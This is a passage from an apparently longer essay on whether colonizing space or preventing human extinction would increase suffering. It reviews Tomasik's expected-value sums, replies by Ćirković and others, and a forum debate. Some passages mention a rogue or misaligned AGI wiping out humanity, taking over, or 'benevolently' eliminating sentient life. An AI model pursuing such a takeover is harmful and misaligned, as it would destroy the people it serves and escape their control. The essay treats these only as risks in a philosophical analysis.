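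The astronomer Milan Ćirković (2018) defends expansion in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres. He argues that humans inherited their aggression from natural selection and that digital minds needn't have it. He also doubts that weapons could destroy a galaxy, because scattering the stars of the Milky Way would take as much energy as converting more than 3,000 Suns entirely into energy. Even ordinary conquest would make little sense, because defenders would have a huge advantage and there would be billions of undefended stars to take instead. Danaher similarly asks why anyone would care what neighbors 200 light-years away are doing.

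These are good replies to the idea that colonies would fight over resources. They are weaker against the idea that religious or political fanaticism would lead to war. Ćirković concedes he can't rule that out, though he thinks fanatics would find it easier to send messages than armies. Torres's argument also works even if war is unlikely, as long as the risk outweighs the dangers of staying on one planet.

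Ćirković also complains that Torres describes simulations full of suffering and ignores the happy ones, which he says would compensate for the suffering even on "the most suffering-averse moral theories". They would not on Tomasik's threshold view, which holds that no amount of happiness makes up for extreme suffering. Ćirković adds that if humanity dies out, wild animals will go on suffering on Earth and elsewhere. This is true, but it favors colonization only if the settlers would help the animals.

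### If someone else would come anyway

Ćirković's best argument is that if humans don't colonize space, they leave it to other species, which might be better than humans at inflicting suffering. Even if humans are the first intelligent species in the Milky Way, he says, the second or the 275th might colonize it instead.

Tomasik had already tried to work out when this argument succeeds. He scores colonization guided by human values at −0.5 and colonization by aliens at −1, so he assumes the human version causes half as much suffering. *P* is the chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe if we didn't. Staying home has an expected score of −*P*, so going first is better whenever *P* is above 0.5.

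But human values might lose control of the expansion, perhaps to a rogue AI or to competition that rewards ruthlessness. Let *Q* be the chance of this, and suppose that the result would be as bad as colonization by aliens. The expected score for going first is now

−1 × *Q* − 0.5 × (1 − *Q*) = −0.5 − 0.5*Q*.

So going first is better only if *P* is greater than 0.5 + 0.5*Q*. If *Q* is 0.5, *P* has to be above 0.75. Tomasik suspects that *Q* is higher than 0.5, and if it is 0.7, *P* has to be above 0.85.

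A rogue AI might cause more or less suffering than aliens would, so Tomasik next gives its result a separate score, *H*. He also assumes that aliens are just as likely to lose control to a rogue AI of their own. With *Q* at 0.5, going first is better if

*H* − 0.5 > *P*(*H* − 1).

When *H* is below 1, *H* − 1 is negative, so dividing by it reverses the inequality. The condition becomes *P* > (*H* − 0.5)/(*H* − 1).

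| Result of a rogue AI | *H* | *P* must be above |
|---|---|---|
| No suffering | 0 | 0.5 |
| As much as alien colonization | −1 | 0.75 |
| Three times as much | −3 | 0.875 |

The worse a rogue AI would be, the less it helps that humans are kinder than aliens, because either species might lose control of its AI. If humans don't settle space, there is at least some chance that nobody will.

Tomasik made up the score of −0.5, and the result depends heavily on it. If colonization guided by human values caused no suffering, *P* would still have to be greater than *Q* in the version without *H*. If it caused more suffering than colonization by aliens, going first would be worse no matter how high *P* was. Tomasik takes this possibility seriously because humans would probably build minds more like our own.

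In his table of beliefs, Tomasik gives 67% to the "Rare Earth" explanation of why we haven't seen any aliens, which is that planets hardly ever produce intelligent life. Human colonization looks worst if this is true and nobody else ever comes, since it would turn dead matter into minds that could suffer. The 67% doesn't imply that *P* is only 33%, because Rare Earth explains why nobody is here yet and *P* depends on whether anyone will ever come.

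Another spacefaring civilization could be quite likely to arise in our region even if life is rare, because new stars may keep forming for trillions of years. Tomasik compares the possibility that such civilizations arise here about once every 10 billion years with the possibility that they arise about once every 10 trillion. Ours appeared within roughly the first 10 billion years, which is a thousand times more likely under the first possibility. If the two started out equally likely, the first now has a probability of about 99.9%, and we should expect others to come. Tomasik doesn't trust this result, since Earth looks alone and life seems hard to start, so he wouldn't put *P* above about 70%. That is slightly below the 0.75 needed to favor going first when *Q* is 0.5 and *H* is −1.

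He also mentions evidence that would lower *P*. He cites an estimate that about 90% of the stars that will ever exist have already formed. Because the universe is expanding, a civilization that started late could also reach fewer galaxies than we could.

*Other Civilizations Would Recover 84% of Our Cosmic Resources* gives a newer, higher estimate of the share of resources humanity could have settled that would go to other civilizations if we never expanded into space. Its best guess is 84%, and its conservative estimate is 64%. Both figures assume that we should choose as if we were also choosing for exact copies of ourselves elsewhere in the universe, which gives extra weight to the possibility that civilizations are common. The share is much lower for someone who considers only what her own actions cause. Tomasik can't easily dismiss the 84%, because he accepted this kind of reasoning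 about copies in 2015.

If suffering is proportional to the resources a civilization uses, that share can replace *P*. At 84%, going first is better when *Q* is 0.5 and *H* is −1, but worse if *H* is −3, or if *Q* is 0.7 and *H* is still −1. These guesses are too rough for anyone to be confident of the answer, and Tomasik says the aliens are a main reason he is unsure whether colonization would increase suffering. Ćirković thinks intelligent life is reasonably common, which would make *P* high. But even if aliens were certain to come, going first would reduce suffering only if humans were likely to treat other minds better than the aliens would. Ćirković says the spread of alien values might be desirable, depending on the values.

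## Whether to prevent extinction: nuclear war, pandemics and AI

Most of the disasters that efforts to reduce the risk of human extinction aim to prevent would leave survivors. A nuclear war that killed two billion people would leave billions alive, and their descendants might still settle space, with values shaped by the war. Preventing such a war might make colonization more humane without making it much more likely. So even if settling space would probably add to suffering, people with Tomasik's values may have less reason to oppose these efforts than it seems.

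Tomasik develops this argument in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* Violence has declined over the centuries and concern for others has spread, but after a catastrophe, whether that happened again would be a matter of chance. Desperate people have little sympathy to spare, especially for computer programs. War also pushes governments to develop technology fast and take risks with it, as the history of nuclear weapons shows. If countries raced to build AGI in the same way, they might skip precautions against suffering. He guesses that the resulting future might be 10% or even 1,000% worse than a cautious one.

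He is less sure that disasters make people crueler in the long run. Humane values might return as civilization recovers, and many of the people he knows who care most about suffering have been through trauma or depression. The survivors' values would also hardly matter if uncontrolled competition shaped the future.

### A sum that comes to zero

In early 2013, Tomasik tried to weigh these effects for nuclear winter, the global cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause. He scored a bad colonization of space at −1 and a good one at +1. His sum uses five numbers:

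- −0.4 is the expected value of colonization, from a 70% chance of −1 and a 30% chance of +1.
- 0.004 is the chance that nuclear winter permanently halts technological progress, so that nobody settles space.
- 0.16 is the chance of nuclear destruction that doesn't halt progress, which he assumes is 40 times as likely.
- 5% is how much less barbaric the future would be without that destruction.
- 0.2 is the chance that humanity colonizes space.

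The value of preventing the destruction is then

(−0.4)(0.004) + (0.16 × 5%)(0.2) = −0.0016 + 0.0016 = 0.

The first term is the harm of allowing a colonization that nuclear winter would have stopped, and the second is the benefit of a kinder civilization. Tomasik admitted that he chose the numbers to cancel out, though he found them plausible. The 5% could represent a 5% chance that war would double the future's suffering, or a 0.5% chance that war would make it eleven times as bad, rather than a typical war making the future 5% worse.

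The answer changes easily. If the 5% is 2.5% instead, the total is −0.0008 and prevention does harm. The sum also seems to contain a mistake. Averting a permanent halt adds to suffering only if humanity then colonizes space, but Tomasik multiplies only the benefit, not the harm, by the 0.2 chance of this. Multiplying both gives −0.00032 + 0.0016 = +0.00128, so prevention does good.

Once both terms include the chance of colonization, that chance no longer affects whether the total is positive. Prevention is then good if the destruction would make the future more than 1% worse (0.4 × 0.004 is 1% of 0.16), which is a much easier test to pass than 5%.

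### Why he stopped supporting most of this work

Tomasik began to doubt the argument almost at once. On 19 March 2013 he added a note to the essay saying he was less convinced by it and more worried that people working to prevent extinction were causing astronomical amounts of suffering in expectation. Later that year he still thought that even pure negative utilitarians might have reason to prevent catastrophes, but he called the question unsettled.

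In July 2015 he added another note, this time to the Center on Long-Term Risk essay. He now thought some catastrophes, such as an attack with an engineered pathogen, had a substantial risk of killing everyone compared with their risk of only causing chaos. He therefore no longer supported reducing extinction risks other than those from AGI.

The corrected sum shows why that comparison matters. If a type of disaster is *k* times as likely to leave survivors as to end humanity, preventing it is good only if the survivable version would make the future more than 0.4/*k* worse. The essay quotes median estimates from the Global Catastrophic Risks Survey of 2008. Treating them as one person's estimates, and counting only disasters that kill over a billion people, gives these rough thresholds:

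| Catastrophe | Over 1 billion dead | Extinction | *k* | Future must be worse by more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural pandemic | 5% | 0.05% | 99 | 0.4% |
| Nuclear wars | 10% | 1% | 9 | 4.4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 10% | 2% | 4 | 10% |
| Nanotech weapons | 10% | 5% | 1 | 40% |

So Tomasik's reason for changing his mind applies well to engineered pathogens, less well to nuclear war, and badly to natural pandemics. He could have kept supporting some of this work, but in his note he rejects all of it except work on AGI. Including disasters that kill fewer than a billion people would lower the thresholds, but smaller disasters would presumably also change a civilization's values less.

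Tomasik was already doubtful about refuges, such as disaster shelters and space colonies built as a backup for humanity. They help humans survive to colonize space without preventing the disaster or the disorder that follows it. They might also make people more careless about the risk. He would consider an exception for refuges that also kept society stable in smaller disasters.

If humans went extinct, another species from Earth might eventually colonize space. Complex life could survive here for another billion years, and only about 400 million years separate early insects from humans. Still, Tomasik guesses that the chance of this is only about 10%, because the species would have to repeat several unlikely steps. It might be kinder than humans, as bonobos might be, or crueler, as chimpanzees might be. At 10%, and leaving aliens aside, human extinction would reduce expected suffering unless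 our successors would cause at least ten times as much as we would.

### Why AGI is an exception

An AGI that wiped out humanity would probably colonize space, because more energy and matter would help with almost any goal. Preventing this kind of extinction would therefore mostly change who colonizes space. Tomasik's objection to other extinction-risk work, that it makes colonization more likely, largely doesn't apply here.

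Tomasik thinks human-controlled AGI is only slightly more likely than not to result in less suffering than uncontrolled AGI, with a probability of 52%. He gives a 53% probability that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organization that has worked on making advanced AI safe, reduces suffering in the far future.

An uncontrolled AGI would have fewer scruples about experimenting on sentient creatures or running suffering subroutines, but humans might deliberately fill space with minds and wildlife. In 2013 Tomasik thought a simple-minded AI might turn the solar system into paperclips and stop there. He later argued that an AI intelligent enough to wipe out humanity would also need scientists, engineers and robots, some of which might suffer. Because the two outcomes are so close, his values give him more reason to prevent especially cruel AI than to keep humans in charge for its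 own sake.

However, Tomasik thinks stopping AGI altogether would probably prevent the vast computing power he fears. In the Omelas essay, he has the impression that perhaps 90% of people have no strong opinion on whether humanity ever develops AGI. He guesses that most would prefer to halt progress toward it if they realized it threatened human survival.

Recent polls of American adults suggest that many now have an opinion about AI. In February 2026, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, 2% said too slowly and 16% weren't sure (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). In June, the Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life, while 9% were more excited than concerned. YouGov (2026) found that majorities of Democrats, Independents and Republicans said progress was too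 fast.

These answers are more consistent with Tomasik's guess that people would accept a halt than with his impression that they are indifferent. But someone can want AI to slow down without wanting to rule out AGI forever, and the polls don't measure how strongly people feel or what people outside the United States think. Tomasik also sees no acceptable way to stop AGI permanently. The collapse of society would stop it, and a world government that banned it might, but most people would regard either as a disaster.

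### Why he wants to cooperate

Tomasik insists that people who share his values should never support a catastrophe, even if they became convinced that it would reduce suffering in the long run. Other people care deeply about preventing mass death, and he thinks disregarding their concerns would be unwise and ineffective. He would himself oppose catastrophes where doing so takes very few resources.

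Tomasik gives similar advice on space colonization. Its opponents have only a tiny chance of stopping it, but by cooperating they might persuade its supporters to prevent much of the suffering it would cause. A bargain would also preserve the benefits if he is wrong and colonization prevents more suffering than it causes.

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) gives an example with two equally powerful groups. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists want to eliminate the suffering in them. If they fight, each has a 50% chance of an outcome worth 100 to it and a 50% chance of one worth 0, for an average of 50. If they instead agree to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with the ones the ecologists care about least, the result might be worth 60 to each side, with no risk of losing everything.

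Suffering reducers aren't as powerful as supporters of colonization, though, and Tomasik accepts that each side's share of a bargain depends on its power. If suffering reducers had a 1% chance of stopping colonization, its supporters would have little reason to give up more than about 1% of what they wanted. That concession could still prevent a lot of suffering if settlers didn't much mind leaving wildlife behind or using painless software. It would prevent far less if the painful programs were also the most profitable. And today's supporters couldn't guarantee that their descendants would keep the bargain.

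Tomasik also compares the choice to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Groups with different values face such choices repeatedly. In the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, the best strategies never defected first. Tomasik therefore argues that suffering reducers should start by cooperating and withdraw cooperation temporarily if the colonizers ignore their concerns.

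In an earlier essay, Tomasik argued that people with unusual values could achieve more by spreading those values than by working to prevent extinction, because doubling a tiny group of supporters is relatively easy. He now disagrees with the essay insofar as it encourages people to defect in many-person prisoner's dilemmas.

Tomasik also worries about backlash. The Unabomber's attacks gave people a way to smear other critics of technology, and suffering reducers could face similar smears if people came to associate them with welcoming disasters. They would then lose their chance to influence how space settlers treat animals and digital minds.

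### Are these reasons only strategic?

Nearly all these arguments are about what would work, so they don't explain what would be wrong with a catastrophe that nobody could anticipate, resist or resent. Philosophers use such a case in the world destruction argument, which Knutsson calls the most common argument against negative utilitarianism. If only suffering counts, and someone could kill everyone, that person would seem to have a duty to do so. Most people find this monstrous and conclude that the theory is false.

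In a 2019 paper in *Inquiry*, Knutsson replies that classical utilitarianism has a similar problem. It would seem to require killing everyone and replacing them with happier beings if the gain in happiness were large enough. A classical utilitarian who rejects negative utilitarianism because of the first case therefore has to explain why the second is less damaging to her own theory. She could say that real killers would cause chaos, or that nobody could be sure of the result, but a negative utilitarian can say the same.

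This is a good answer to classical utilitarians, but it doesn't answer people who think killing everyone would be wrong whatever the consequences, since they can reject both theories.

Tomasik's values include some other restraints. He gives a tenth of his "moral parliament" to things other people care about. He also says he may have a few moral rules that don't depend on consequences, and he thinks people should keep solemn promises and not betray their friends, even for good ends. But a 10% share can be outvoted, and rules about promises and friends wouldn't protect strangers. His argument for compromise is meant to persuade even people who don't care about anyone else's goals, so it has to be mainly strategic. A general rule against killing would be a firmer safeguard because it wouldn't depend on anyone's predictions.

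### The case for preventing extinction

Some people argue that humanity should survive to keep its options open. Extinction is irreversible, but if our descendants learn that colonizing space would be bad, they can choose not to do it. Tomasik replies that this works only if future people do the right thing, and he expects most of them to favor creating more minds.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz support reducing extinction risk but largely agree with him on this point. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, they argue that people good enough to give up colonization for moral reasons would probably have colonized space fairly humanely anyway. The worst futures would have indifferent or malicious rulers, who wouldn't give up colonization. In Brauner and Grosse-Holz's invented example, the option not to colonize raises the score of a future run by good people from −10 to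 0 on a suffering-focused view, while a future run by indifferent agents stays at −100.

They have other reasons to think survival looks better than suffering-focused people might expect. Efforts to prevent extinction often reduce smaller catastrophes too, and promote peace and international cooperation. They estimate that preventing the smaller catastrophes has about half the long-term benefit of preventing extinction. They also think aliens or another species settling space in our place would probably have values further from our own.

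Brauner and Grosse-Holz also roughly estimate the benefit of future people discovering and relieving suffering that already exists in the universe. They assume a 20% chance that the universe already contains things we would care about, and that if it does, a quarter of altruistic effort would go toward reducing what is bad. They also assume 40 times as much altruistic effort as effort spent on making things worse. On these assumptions, for every 100 units of effort, about 2.5 would create suffering and about 5 would relieve it.

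Anthony DiGiovanni, who defends suffering-focused views, thinks a ratio above 10 to 1 is too optimistic, because many people who mean well would want to create more life, and more suffering with it. At 10 to 1, about 10 units would create suffering and only 4.5 would relieve it. The two are equal at 21 to 1, and nobody knows the real ratio well enough to say whether it is above or below that. The estimate also leaves out new suffering that people cause as a by-product of pursuing other goals, including suffering subroutines, which are one of Tomasik's main worries.

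DiGiovanni also questions how much the smaller catastrophes strengthen the case. Many people work on a risk because it could end humanity, so they probably won't pick the most efficient ways to prevent disasters that humanity would survive. But he thinks preventing the catastrophes most likely to damage global cooperation could be promising even on suffering-focused views. He opposes any attempt to increase extinction risk, partly because of moral uncertainty and ordinary moral rules.

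Brauner and Grosse-Holz concede that, on the moral view most hostile to their case, targeted work against extinction is probably "somewhat unexciting or neutral". They make an exception for work on misaligned AI, because such an AI would also colonize space. Their position is therefore closer to Tomasik's than the titles suggest. Both sides treat AGI as a special case and disagree mainly about how much good the other work against extinction does besides keeping humanity alive.

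### Survival or a better future

In March 2025, the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to do as much good as possible, held a week-long debate on whether it is better "on the margin" to reduce the chance of our extinction or to increase the value of futures in which we survive (*Existential Choices Debate Week*). For someone like Tomasik, the second choice avoids much of the problem, because it can reduce suffering without making colonization more likely.

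Participants soon disagreed about what extinction meant. The organizers had defined "our" to include all intelligent life that originates on Earth, so it might not count as extinction if an AI killed every human. One participant in the *Discussion Thread* ignored this definition because it departed so far from the ordinary meaning. An organizer suggested counting an AI takeover as extinction only if the AI had no conscious or morally valuable experiences, but another participant objected that people would disagree about what was morally valuable.

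One participant expected the future to be bad on average, which raised the question of why they shouldn't try to make extinction more likely. Someone answered that this would be hard without breaking good rules, such as those against lying and killing people. Another suggested that people with this view could openly argue against reducing extinction risk instead. Tomasik does something close to this, although he puts more emphasis on bargaining.

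In *jackva's Quick takes*, the forum user jackva thought the whole debate was a mistake, because few projects clearly favor one goal over the other and because discussing whether to trade away human survival could alienate potential allies. The first reason is fair for work on international cooperation, which helps with both goals, but weaker for refuges, which mainly help humanity survive.

Some suffering-focused writers now focus on AI governance. *The Case for Suffering-Focused AI Governance* discusses how laws and institutions could keep AI from causing suffering. In *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, Jonathan Leighton and David Veldran (2026) call for responsible human control and international cooperation based on compassion. They warn that an AI could follow its designers' values perfectly and still spread factory farming or create digital minds that suffer, if the designers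 didn't care enough about preventing suffering. They also list the "benevolent" elimination of sentient life among the dangers of misaligned AI.
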